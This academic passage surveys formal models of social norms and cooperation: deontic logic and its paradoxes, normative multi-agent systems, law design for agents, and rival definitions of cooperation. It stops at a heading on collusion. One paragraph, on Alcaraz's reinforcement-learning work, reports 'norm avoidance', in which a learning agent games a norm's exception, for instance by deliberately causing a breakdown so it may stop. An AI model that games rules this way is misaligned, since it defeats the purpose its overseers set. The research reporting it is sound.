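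*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates an evolutionary theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay in the language of reinforcement learning. In this version, a norm is a pair of policies, where a policy assigns an action to each signal that a player might see. The first policy is the one the norm prescribes to the player, and the second is the one the player expects the opponent to follow. With two signals, red and green, and two actions, stop and go, there are four policies: obey the signal, do the opposite, always stop and always go. There are therefore 4 × 4 = 16 possible norms.

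Suppose two cars meet at a crossing. In a commonly used version of this game, both drivers get 3 if both stop. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get 0. A norm is rational if the action it prescribes is a best reply to the behavior it predicts from the other driver. "Always go, and expect the other to go" fails, because a driver who expects the other to go should stop. "Always go, and expect the other to stop" is rational, but two drivers who both hold it will crash. A norm is consistent if the action it prescribes is still a best reply when the other driver holds the same norm. "Obey the signal, and expect the other to obey it" can be consistent, and two drivers who share it are then in a correlated equilibrium.

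Whether it is consistent depends on the signals. Suppose they are never both green and are both red half of the time. A driver who sees red knows that the other also sees red with probability 2/3. Stopping is worth 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 7/3 and going is worth 3.5 × 2/3 = 7/3, so the driver gains nothing by running the light. If both lights were red more often, the driver would gain by running it. On average, each driver gets 2.625 with these signals, about 2.33 in the equilibrium without signals where both choose at random, and 2.25 with an ordinary traffic light, where exactly one side is red at any time.

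Puelma Touzel then lets the norms compete under the replicator dynamic. When both lights are red half the time, the population ends up obeying the signal from nearly every starting point. When both are red less often, a substantial share of starting points leads to the reverse norm, stopping on green and going on red. This reverse norm is the kind of alternative that Lewis's clause 5 requires. How arbitrary the ordinary norm is depends on the statistics of the signals, which broadly fits O'Connor's view.

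The pair of policies still does not account for Gilbert's "ought", because the model uses the second policy only to work out which action is the best reply. A driver who predicts that the other car will stop therefore has the same norm in this model as a driver who thinks the other car is obliged to stop. To capture Bicchieri's normative expectations, the model would also have to represent obligation. Logicians have tried to do this by writing norms directly as statements about what people must or may do.

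## Can norms be written as statements in a logic of obligation?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Deontic logicians write down the content of a norm, such as "Ana ought to cooperate", and work out what follows from it, without considering whether or why anybody obeys it. Game theorists instead define a norm by describing what people do, want and expect of one another. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951, modelling it on the logic of necessity and possibility.

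### Standard deontic logic

In the most studied system, O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", where *p* can be any statement. With ¬ for "not", the other two operators follow from it:

- P*p*, "*p* is permitted", is short for ¬O¬*p*: the opposite of *p* is not obligatory.
- F*p*, "*p* is forbidden", is short for O¬*p*: the opposite of *p* is obligatory.

The system contains ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that *q* follows from *p* and *p* → *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists two axioms and one rule that logicians add to it:

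- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it is obligatory that *q* holds if *p* does, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory.
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. A statement and its opposite are never both obligatory.
- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem of the system, so is O*p*.

Logicians interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has at least one ideal alternative, where everything obligatory in the original world is true. O*p* is true if *p* is true in all the ideal worlds, P*p* if it is true in at least one, and F*p* if it is true in none. D holds because there is always an ideal world, and *p* and ¬*p* cannot both be true in it. Unlike necessity, obligation does not imply truth, because the actual world need not be one of the ideal ones.

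Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma has four worlds, one for each cell of the table. Suppose mutual cooperation is the only ideal world, and let *a* and *b* stand for "Ana cooperates" and "Ben cooperates". Then O*a* and O*b* are true even if both players defect and expect each other to defect. These formulas make explicit the "ought" that Gilbert found missing from Lewis's definition, but the logician assumes it without explaining where it comes from.

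In the same small model, O(¬*b* → *a*) and O(¬*b* → ¬*a*) are both true, because Ben cooperates in the only ideal world, and a conditional that starts with "if Ben defects" cannot be false there. The formulas therefore give no guidance on what Ana should do if Ben defects.

Necessitation also has the odd result that every theorem is obligatory. "It is raining or it isn't" is a theorem, so it is obligatory that it rains or doesn't. Something is therefore obligatory in every world, even one without any agents. Most logicians put up with this because it keeps the mathematics simple.

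### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published a more troubling example in 1941. Let *m* stand for "the letter is in the post", *b* for "the letter is burnt", and ∨ for "or".

1. *m* → (*m* ∨ *b*) is a truth of propositional logic.
2. O(*m* → (*m* ∨ *b*)) follows by necessitation.
3. O*m* → O(*m* ∨ *b*) follows by K.
4. O*m* is the assumption that someone ought to post the letter.
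5. O(*m* ∨ *b*) follows from lines 3 and 4.

Someone who ought to post a letter therefore ought to post it or burn it. Burning it breaks the first obligation but fulfils the second, so they can claim to have done something right.

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda thought that the conclusion was true but strange to say, since nobody who knew that the letter had to be posted would bother to state something weaker. That is a fair point about conversation, but it doesn't help with a similar example that Arthur Prior published in 1958. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, it seems to be obligatory that Smith has been robbed and that Jones helps him. By the same steps as before, it is obligatory that Smith has been robbed, which looks false rather than just strange to say.

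Both derivations rely on the principle that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Some logicians reject the principle, but they then need another way to infer that someone who ought to bring bread and milk ought to bring bread. Others think that Prior's example involves a conditional obligation, to help Smith if someone robs him, and that the formula misrepresents the condition.

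### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that conditional obligations are a serious problem for the standard system. He described a man, whom later writers call Jones, with four statements:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
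- He does not go.

All four could easily be true, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation leads to a contradiction in ten lines:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | Premise |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | Premise |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Premise |
| 4 | ¬*g* | Premise |
| 5 | O(*g* → *t*) → (O*g* → O*t*) | Axiom K |
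| 6 | O*g* → O*t* | From 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O*t* | From 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O¬*t* | From 3 and 4 |
| 9 | O*t* → ¬O¬*t* | Axiom D |
| 10 | ¬O¬*t* | From 7 and 9 |

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other.

Other translations avoid the contradiction but make a premise redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*g* alone. If line 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from ¬*g* alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is always true in propositional logic. For the same reason, ¬*g* would also imply that if Jones goes, he ought to burn down the house.

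Giving up axiom D doesn't help much either. O*t* and O¬*t* could then both be true, but if they were, everything would be obligatory. This follows because *t* → (¬*t* → *q*) is a logical truth for any *q*, and necessitation and two uses of K turn it into O*t* → (O¬*t* → O*q*).

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force when someone violates another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the examples of a fine for returning library books late and an apology for hurting a friend, and points out that blame, compensation and punishment all involve such obligations. Codes of conduct need them to cover what happens when people break rules. Machines fail too, and *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's survey of the field from the late 1990s, describes computer scientists who used deontic logic to specify what a system must do to recover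 after failing to do what it should.

### Conditional obligation

Many logicians responded by adding an operator with two places. O(*q* | *p*) means "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". In a version that Bengt Hansson published in 1969, worlds are ranked from best to worst, and O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds among those where *p* holds. For Jones, a suitable ranking from best to worst is:

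1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

In the best world of all, the man in Chisholm's example goes to help his neighbours, so he ought to go. He tells them he is coming in the best world where he goes, but not in the best world where he stays at home. All of Chisholm's statements can be true together, and none follows from the others.

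But suppose Jones is at home and wants to know what he ought to do now. In Hansson's semantics, an unconditional obligation depends on the best worlds overall. Jones tells his neighbours he is coming in those worlds, so he ought to tell them even though he isn't going. To reach the sensible conclusion that he ought not to tell them, he would have to infer O¬*t* from ¬*g* and O(¬*t* | ¬*g*). This step is called factual detachment, and Hansson's semantics does not allow it. Adding it while keeping deontic detachment, the step from O*g* and O(*t* | *g*) to O*t*, brings back the contradiction.

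A common compromise is to allow factual detachment only when nobody can change the condition any more. Other logicians allow it without restriction and give up deontic detachment. James Forrester's 1984 example of the gentle murderer shows why unrestricted factual detachment is risky. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Suppose he is going to kill her. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so by the principle behind Ross's paradox, he ought to kill her.

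### Time and action

Other logicians add times to the formulas. Suppose that on Monday Ana promises to help Ben on Friday. On Monday it is true that she ought not to apologise on Saturday, because she ought to keep her promise and would then have nothing to apologise for. If she breaks the promise on Friday, it becomes true that she ought to apologise on Saturday. The two obligations conflict, but they are never in force at the same time.

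Adding time to the logic works well for broken promises, but some rules have no "before" and "after". Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot imagined a holiday cottage with such rules. There ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. All the rules apply at the same moment, and in many temporal systems the contradiction returns. McNamara and Prakken add that time doesn't solve Chisholm's own example. Jones may have decided to stay at home, but while he can still warn his neighbours, he can usually still go, so it isn't yet settled that he will stay.

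Another approach applies obligation to actions instead of states of affairs. In John-Jules Meyer's 1988 system, an action is forbidden if doing it always leads to a state of violation, and obligatory if not doing it always leads to one. The original system has no formula for the fact that Jones did not go. Meyer suggested adding one, but the extended system implies that Ana ought to keep her promise and also apologise for breaking it. Logicians call this conclusion the pragmatic oddity, and several other repairs also lead to it.

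Thinking about actions does correct a different mistake. Suppose Ana has $5 and can keep it or make a bet that leaves her with either $10 or nothing. The best world is the one where she bets and wins, so a logic based only on the best worlds implies that she ought to bet. John Horty, who discussed this example in 2001, compared whole actions instead. One action is better than another if each of its possible results is at least as good as every possible result of the other, and the reverse is not true. Neither betting nor keeping the money is better in this sense, so Ana has no obligation to do either.

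Horty also discussed Professor Procrastinate, an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has been invited to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. He could write the review, but he won't if he accepts. He ought to accept if we judge by what he could do, but decline if we judge by what he will do. Horty can represent both answers by changing how much of the professor's future counts as part of the decision, but the logic alone does not settle which to use. Jones is in a similar position while he can still go.

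### Defeasible rules

In a defeasible logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. For example, someone who has concluded that a bird flies can withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Daniel Bonevac applied this idea to contrary-to-duty obligations in 1998. Suppose Jones ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbours if he goes. We can provisionally conclude that he ought to tell them. If we then learn that he isn't going, we withdraw that conclusion and infer that he ought not to tell them.

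The approach is attractive because rules with exceptions are common in law and in instructions for robots, but it can confuse an exception with a violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, illustrate this with another set of cottage rules by Prakken and Sergot: there ought to be no fence; if there is a fence, it ought to be white; if the cottage is near a cliff, there ought to be a fence. An owner who puts up a fence near a cliff is covered by the exception and has done nothing wrong, while an owner who puts one up elsewhere has broken the ban and ought to take the fence down. If the logic withdraws the ban as soon as there is a fence, it treats the two cases alike and doesn't imply that the second owner ought to remove the fence.

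### Can a norm be true or false?

All these repairs treat obligations as statements that can be true or false. But in 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that a command such as "John, leave the room!" is neither. In a valid inference, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, so it seems that commands cannot be premises or conclusions, and that there can be no logic of norms. Yet some norms do seem to follow from others. For example, if nobody may smoke in the building, then Mary may not smoke there.

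One response is to separate norms from statements about them. A traffic warden who says "You may park here for an hour" can create a permission by saying so. A passer-by who says the same words reports that a permission exists, and the report can be false. The philosopher Carlos Alchourrón argued that only such reports have a logic based on truth. This distinction helps in describing real legal codes, where two statutes may require opposite things, because a lawyer can report both requirements without contradicting herself.

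But it still has to be clear how a set of norms makes such a report true. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed an answer in 2000, which they called input/output logic. A norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning "if *a* is the case, *x* ought to be the case". The pair has no truth value and works more like an instruction in a program. Given a set of norms *G* and a set of facts *A*, the simplest version has three steps:

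1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. For every norm (*a*, *x*) whose condition *a* is now on the list, collect *x*.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from what has been collected.

In symbols, out(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*))), where Cn(*X*) is the set of all logical consequences of *X* and *G*(…) is the collecting step. The report "*x* is obligatory" is true if *x* is in the output.

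Chisholm's norms become (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The only fact is ¬*g*, so the first and third norms apply. The output contains *g* and ¬*t*, meaning that Jones ought to go and ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. This is the pragmatic oddity again. In a stronger version, where outputs can trigger further norms, *g* also produces *t*, which contradicts ¬*t*.

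Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore add a restriction for facts that nobody can change any more. They look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts, and count something as obligatory only if all of those sets produce it. Any set that includes (⊤, *g*) produces *g*, which contradicts the fact ¬*g*, so that norm is excluded. The other two norms remain and produce ¬*t*, which means Jones ought not to tell them he is coming. This is the answer people expect.

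A program that also has to record what Jones did wrong would need to run the norms again without the restriction, because the restricted output omits the duty to go. Ross's paradox also remains in this version, because the third step adds every logical consequence, so a norm to post the letter still produces "post it or burn it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, because an obligation is now the output of a procedure, it is unclear how to express statements such as "it is permissible that it is obligatory that *p*", or how to combine the system with logics of belief and action. Of these repairs, input/output logic seems the most natural for a written code, where the norms are already a list of rules, but less natural for moral reasoning in ordinary language.

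### Rules that say what counts as what

Regulative norms require, permit or forbid something. Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle made famous. For example, raising a hand counts as a bid in an auction but not in a classroom. Nobody can violate this rule, because someone who keeps their hand down has simply not made a bid.

Regulative norms often depend on constitutive ones. "The highest bidder must pay" applies to nobody until some gesture counts as a bid. One can write both norms as pairs, (hand raised in an auction, bid) and (highest bid, pay), but a program has to handle their outputs differently. It can add "bid" to its set of facts, but if it added "pay", which is only a requirement, it would record the buyer as having already paid.

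Deontic logic had few applications in early legal software. Part of the reason may be that many legal concepts, such as "vehicle" and "nationality", are purely definitional, as McNamara and Prakken suggest. A court applying a ban on vehicles in a park may find the ban clear and spend all its time deciding whether an electric scooter counts as a vehicle. Similarly, the formula O*a* can state that Ana ought to cooperate, but it doesn't specify which of her actions count as cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the labels on the table specify this. Elsewhere, somebody has to write a constitutive norm, which is as hard as defining cooperation itself.

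### Norms for groups of programs

Computer scientists turned to deontic logic because they needed to distinguish what is the case from what ought to be. For example, borrowers ought to return library books within three weeks. A library database that encoded this rule as a fact could not store a record of a late book, but if the rule is encoded as a norm, the database can store the record and mark it as a violation.

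Researchers on normative multi-agent systems apply the logic of obligation to groups of programs or robots that act independently. Pigozzi and van der Torre define such a system as one in which the norms are written down explicitly, the agents can decide whether to follow them, and rules specify how far the agents may change them. The old question of detachment matters more when there are several agents. Makinson gives the example of John, who owes Peter $1,000. If John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. By deontic detachment, Peter must give John a receipt now, because John ought to pay. That would be reasonable only if Peter could rely on John to pay.

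Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines explicit norms with a program that learns by trial and error. According to Alcaraz, logical reasoning about norms is transparent but works poorly in large and uncertain environments, while a program that only learns from penalties adapts well but gives no guarantee about what it has learned. His system, π-NoCCHIO, gives the learner a set of advisors representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and a symbolic reasoning component decides whether it applies. The learner then adjusts its behaviour to respect the norms as well as to earn rewards. Alcaraz tested such agents in simulated taxi environments, with norms such as a ban on speeding.

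The system needs explicit norms, which people often have to write by hand. The reasons for exceptions are even harder to list, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts those reasons from data. Alcaraz builds on Emery Neufeld's earlier design for a norm-guided learner, in which each state of the environment has labels and constitutive norms determine whether those labels amount to a violation.

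Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to get around a norm instead of complying with it. If a ban on stopping in the road has an exception for breakdowns, a car might learn to cause a breakdown so that it can stop without violating the norm as written. This is a practical form of the difficulty with defeasible rules, since an exception can apply in the logic regardless of who brought it about.

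Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, study how to choose norms with as few restrictions as possible. In their example, three factories, A, B and C, must each dump waste into a river on one day of every three-day cycle. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law is a set of banned actions, and everything else is allowed. The factories can choose their days in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and three of these kill the fish.

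| Law | Bans | Choices allowed | Allowed choices that kill the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factory has its own day | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| A may not use day 1, B day 2 or C day 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| A may not use day 1 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| No law | 0 | 27 | 3 |

Shi and Naumov call a law useful if nothing prohibited can happen while everyone obeys. The law with three bans is useful, and removing any of its bans would put the fish at risk. The law with one ban is not useful, but they call it gap-free because at least one factory is responsible whenever the fish die. If all three dump on day 1, A has broken the law. If all three dump on day 2 or day 3, nobody has broken it, but B and C are both responsible, because either could have saved the fish by choosing day 1, when A may not dump. Without any law, no factory can guarantee on its own that the fish survive, so nobody is responsible. The law with one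 ban leaves the factories more room than the law with three bans to agree on a schedule among themselves.

Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. For useful laws, the task amounts to choosing the fewest actions such that every prohibited outcome includes at least one of them. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades and have fast methods for finding approximate solutions. Shi and Naumov show how to use these methods for both kinds of law.

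Some formal laws ban an action for every agent, rather than for particular agents. Suppose two agents can each choose heads or tails, and matching choices are prohibited. If the law bans only heads, both agents must choose tails and will match. The only law that prevents a match therefore bans both actions, which leaves the agents nothing to do. To avoid this, the lawmaker has to treat the agents differently, as traffic lights do when they stop cars on one road and let cars on the other go.

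The model has no payoffs, so it cannot show whether a factory would gain by breaking the law. It covers a single round, so it has no contrary-to-duty rules for what the other factories should do after a violation. It also starts from a complete list of prohibited outcomes. Everyone can agree that the list should include killing the fish, but a lawmaker who wanted the factories to cooperate would first have to decide which outcomes count as cooperation.

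## Can cooperation be defined by its results?

A lawmaker who wants Ana and Ben to cooperate needs a way to tell which outcomes count as cooperation. Several researchers have proposed definitions that use only the players' actions and payoffs, so an observer doesn't need to know what anyone intended. Four of these definitions differ on which outcomes count as cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0.

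### A good outcome that takes more than one player

One of these definitions appears in a 1998 volume on game theory and animal behaviour edited by the biologists Lee Dugatkin and Hudson Reeve. It defines cooperation as an outcome that is good for the members of a group, by some suitable measure of fitness, and that they can achieve only through collective action. An individual behaves cooperatively by doing its part to make such an outcome possible. If Ana does her part and Ben defects, Ana has behaved cooperatively, but no cooperation has taken place.

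The definition has no formula, but we can write one for a game. Let *v*ᵢ be the highest payoff that player *i* can guarantee whatever the others do. An outcome *s* is cooperation if *u*ᵢ(*s*) > *v*ᵢ for every player *i*. Ana and Ben can each guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. Only mutual cooperation gives both of them more than 1, so it is the only outcome that meets the definition.

This formula requires every member to gain. The 1998 wording is looser, since it allows individuals to lose and doesn't specify how to measure what is good for the group. If "good for the group" means a higher total, Ana's cooperating alone qualifies, because it raises the total from 2 to 4, even though she gets nothing.

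Everyone in the group also affects the outcome, so it can't show how cooperative one player is. Ana's result depends on who her partners are. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* addresses this by assessing one agent at a time with many different sets of partners.

### A better equilibrium

Under another definition, players cooperate when they play a Nash equilibrium *s* that is Pareto-better than some other Nash equilibrium *s*′, meaning that *u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*′) for every player *i* and *u*ᵢ(*s*) > *u*ᵢ(*s*′) for at least one. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar goal for learning algorithms, which is that they should end up in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium if the game has one. Baumann considers this a weak notion of cooperation and therefore a realistic one.

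The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so there is no worse equilibrium to compare it with. Under the definition, nothing in this game counts as cooperation, even if Ana and Ben both choose the action labelled "cooperate".

Repeating the game changes this. Say that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If Ana always cooperates, her expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ ≥ 1/3, and both players cooperating in this way is then an equilibrium. With δ = 1/2, for example, Ana expects 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium too, but both players do worse in it.

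Tying cooperation to equilibrium has the odd result that two players who both give way in the game of Chicken are not cooperating. In Baumann's version, each player gets 3 if both give way and 0 if both refuse. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Both giving way is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 4 instead of 3 by refusing. The equilibria that meet Baumann's standard are the two in which only one player gives way.

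Some games have many equilibria that meet the standard, and the players may disagree about which is fair. Suppose Ana and Ben can share 100 hours in a workshop if they agree on a split, and otherwise get none. Ana could use all 100 hours, but Ben has work for only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could have gained, which is about 67 hours for Ana and 33 for Ben. Neither split allows a Pareto improvement. Ben could sincerely call the second one exploitation while Ana calls it cooperation. Baumann sees this vagueness as an obstacle to cooperation in realistic settings.

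### Weight on the other player's payoff

Baumann also describes cooperation as a matter of degree. Player 1 maximises *V*₁ + α*V*₂, where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two players' expected payoffs and α is a number from 0 to 1. The player is purely selfish at α = 0 and weighs both payoffs equally at α = 1.

In the running game, a player who cooperates instead of defecting always gives up 1 and gives the other player 3. If Ben cooperates, Ana values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 4. If Ben defects, she values cooperating at 4α and defecting at 1 + α. The difference is 3α − 1 in both cases, so when α is above 1/3, cooperation is the better choice whatever Ben does. With α = 1/2 for both players, the game becomes:

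| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| **Ana defects** | 4, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Bicchieri's norm of cooperation had the same threshold of 1/3, but mutual defection was still a second equilibrium, because a norm-follower minds being cheated. By contrast, a player with a weight above 1/3 cooperates even when the other player defects.

The threshold differs from game to game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest share of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. In the running game, a share *x* is enough if 3 + 6*x* ≥ 4 + 4*x*, so the selfishness level is 1/2. With that share added, Ana counts her own payoff 1.5 times and Ben's 0.5 times, which is again a weight of 1/3 on his. In a version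 with ten players, where each cooperator loses 1 and gives 3 to each of the others, a weight of 1/27 is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma that is the paper's first example, the weight has to be 1/2. An agent with α = 0.4 would therefore cooperate in the running game and defect in that prisoner's dilemma, so a tester can't determine an agent's weight from its record in a single game.

Baumann suggests estimating the weight from behaviour by starting with a guess and revising it after each action. An agent could then match its partner's estimated weight, which would be a more gradual form of tit-for-tat. But if Ben cooperates in one round of the running game, Ana learns at most that his weight is 1/3 or more. In the repeated game she learns even less, because a selfish Ben would also cooperate if he expected her to punish defection.

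Outside rewards can also hide how much weight players give to one another. Baumann simulated a prisoner's dilemma with ten learning agents, each of which began by cooperating a quarter of the time. On their own, the agents all ended up defecting, but they came to cooperate with high probability when a planner learned which rewards and punishments to hand out. The planner changed the agents' incentives but not the weight they gave to one another.

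### Correlated actions and good performance

Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, define cooperation as a property of coordinated actions that improve a system's performance. They measure it with the index

ψ = ρ × *J*,

where ρ is a non-negative measure of the correlation between the agents' actions and *J* measures how well the whole system does. The index is zero if the actions are independent, however good the result.

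In the running game, let *J* be the average total payoff per round, and let ρ be the mutual information between the two players' actions, which is the number of bits that one player's action reveals about the other's.

| How Ana and Ben play | ρ | *J* | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both cooperate on heads and defect on tails, using one coin | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One coin decides which of them defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 4 | 4 |
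| Each tosses their own coin | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Two players who always cooperate score zero on the index, because an action that never varies carries no information. The ordinary correlation coefficient would be undefined for them, since its formula divides by the variation in each player's actions and would give zero divided by zero. The index ranks constant cooperators below a pair who defect together half the time, and it gives that pair the same score as two players who take turns exploiting each other.

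Cuervo and Alzate used the idea behind the index to train agents, and did not design the index for scoring finished behaviour in a game this small. During training, each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase both its own rewards and an estimate of the mutual information. Cuervo and Alzate tested this in a simulated world where agents harvest a renewable resource, and concluded that maximising mutual information promoted cooperation. Agents in such a world have to respond to changing conditions, so their actions vary even when they cooperate well. Correlation may therefore be useful in training even if it is a poor definition of cooperation.

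### Four hard cases

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy test for a definition of cooperation because its actions are already labeled "cooperate" and "defect". The following cases have no such labels, but most people have a fairly clear view of whether at least the first three involve cooperation.

| Case | Good outcome through collective action | Pareto-better equilibrium | Weight on the other's payoff | Correlation × performance |
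|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who never interact | No | No | No verdict | No, unless something else lines up their actions |
| Forced redistribution | No, if everyone must gain | No | No, once the payoffs include the penalty | Yes, if payment follows demand |
| Members of a mafia | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they care about each other | Yes, if their actions vary together |
| Pure coordination | Yes | Yes | No verdict | Only if their actions vary together |

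A potter in Peru and a beekeeper in Norway never interact. Each gets 2 for working well and 0 otherwise, whatever the other does. Both work well, which maximises their joint payoff, so a definition of cooperation as maximising joint welfare would include them. The requirement of collective action excludes them, because each can guarantee 2 alone. Working well is also their only equilibrium, so it isn't better than another one, though it does meet Baumann's standard of leaving no room for improvement. Their weights could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing what they do. The correlation index is correctly zero if they work independently. But if both rest on Sundays, the shared calendar correlates their actions, and the index counts this as cooperation.

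**Forced redistribution.** A rich person pays a tax because the state would punish them for refusing. Their payoff falls from 10 to 9, and a poor person's rises from 1 to 4. The rich person loses, so this is not a Pareto improvement on the situation before the tax, and it fails any definition that requires every member to gain. The total rises from 11 to 13, so if only the total matters, the transfer could count as cooperation, as long as a tax office's work counts as collective action. An observer who didn't know about the penalty would see someone give up 1 so that another person could gain 3, and would infer a weight of at least 1/3 on the other person's payoff. With the penalty included, a weight of zero explains the payment equally well. The correlation index gives a misleading result more easily. If the rich person pays whenever the collector calls and at no other time, the actions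 of the rich person and the collector are correlated and the total is higher, so the score is positive.

Suppose two gangsters in a mafia face the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" means keeping quiet about each other's crimes. Both do better than they could alone, and their silence is a Pareto-better equilibrium if they expect to keep working together. If they are fond of each other, they may also have weights above 1/3. All this seems to describe the gangsters correctly, since they do cooperate. The case troubles people because the gangsters extort a shopkeeper, whose losses appear in none of these calculations.

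In a pure coordination game, Ana and Ben want to eat together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. If they meet at Luigi's, each gets 1, which neither could guarantee alone. Both also do better than in the equilibrium where they choose at random and get 1/2 each on average. But if Ana expects Ben to be at Luigi's, she will go there whether she is completely selfish or cares about him, so the weight each puts on the other's payoff makes no difference to what they do. The correlation index is zero if they always go to Luigi's and 1 bit × 2 = 2 if they follow a coin toss between the two restaurants, although they eat together equally often in both cases.

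### Altruism and coordination

The definitions disagree about these cases partly because "cooperation" overlaps with other words. Biologists often start from a classification by William Hamilton. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a case study of cooperation in a bacterium, uses it to separate the terms. Behaviour is mutually beneficial if it helps both the actor and the recipient, selfish if it helps the actor and harms the recipient, altruistic if it harms the actor and helps the recipient, and spiteful if it harms both.

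By this scheme, each player's cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is altruistic, since it lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Yet two such acts together leave both players better off than mutual defection. Hamilton's categories depend on effects over a whole lifetime, so if Ana and Ben expect to meet again often enough, and Ben would punish defection, cooperating benefits Ana in the long run and becomes an act of mutual benefit.

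*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* defines cooperation as any behaviour that benefits someone else, and altruism as a willingness to give up payoffs for another's benefit. By these definitions, a selfish shopkeeper who serves a customer is cooperating but not being altruistic.

This use of the word is very broad. A grazing cow that stirs up insects benefits the birds that eat them, but few people would say that the cow cooperates with the birds. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* cites a narrower definition, in which cooperative behaviour benefits a recipient and evolved because of that benefit. This presumably excludes the cow, but applying it requires knowing the behaviour's history as well as its payoffs. The same article cites another definition, in which individuals cooperate if they act to achieve a shared goal. This definition depends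 on what the individuals are trying to do, which none of the four formulas includes.

Coordination means fitting actions together, whether or not people's interests conflict. *Scaffolding individuality* gives the example of people who cross a street in opposite directions and all keep to the right. The only purpose they need to share is not bumping into one another. Nobody has to give anything up to keep right, whereas a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up what they could gain by defecting.

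Authors disagree about whether coordination is a kind of cooperation. GovAI's agenda covers problems of pure common interest as well as mixed motives, so it includes cases like the street crossing. A robotics survey, *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), treats coordination as a special case of cooperation in which shared information links the robots' decisions. In ordinary speech, though, people can coordinate without cooperating, as two hostile armies do when they agree on the hour of a battle.

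Players can also fail to cooperate, and miss a better outcome, without any of them defecting. *What counts as defection?* informally defines a defector as someone who raises their own payoff at the group's expense. In the stag hunt from Miller's objection to Lewis, a hunter who hunts hare for fear of being left alone with the stag does not fit this definition. If the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gets 1 instead of 2, and if the other hunts hare, the choice doesn't lower the other's payoff.

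### Collusion

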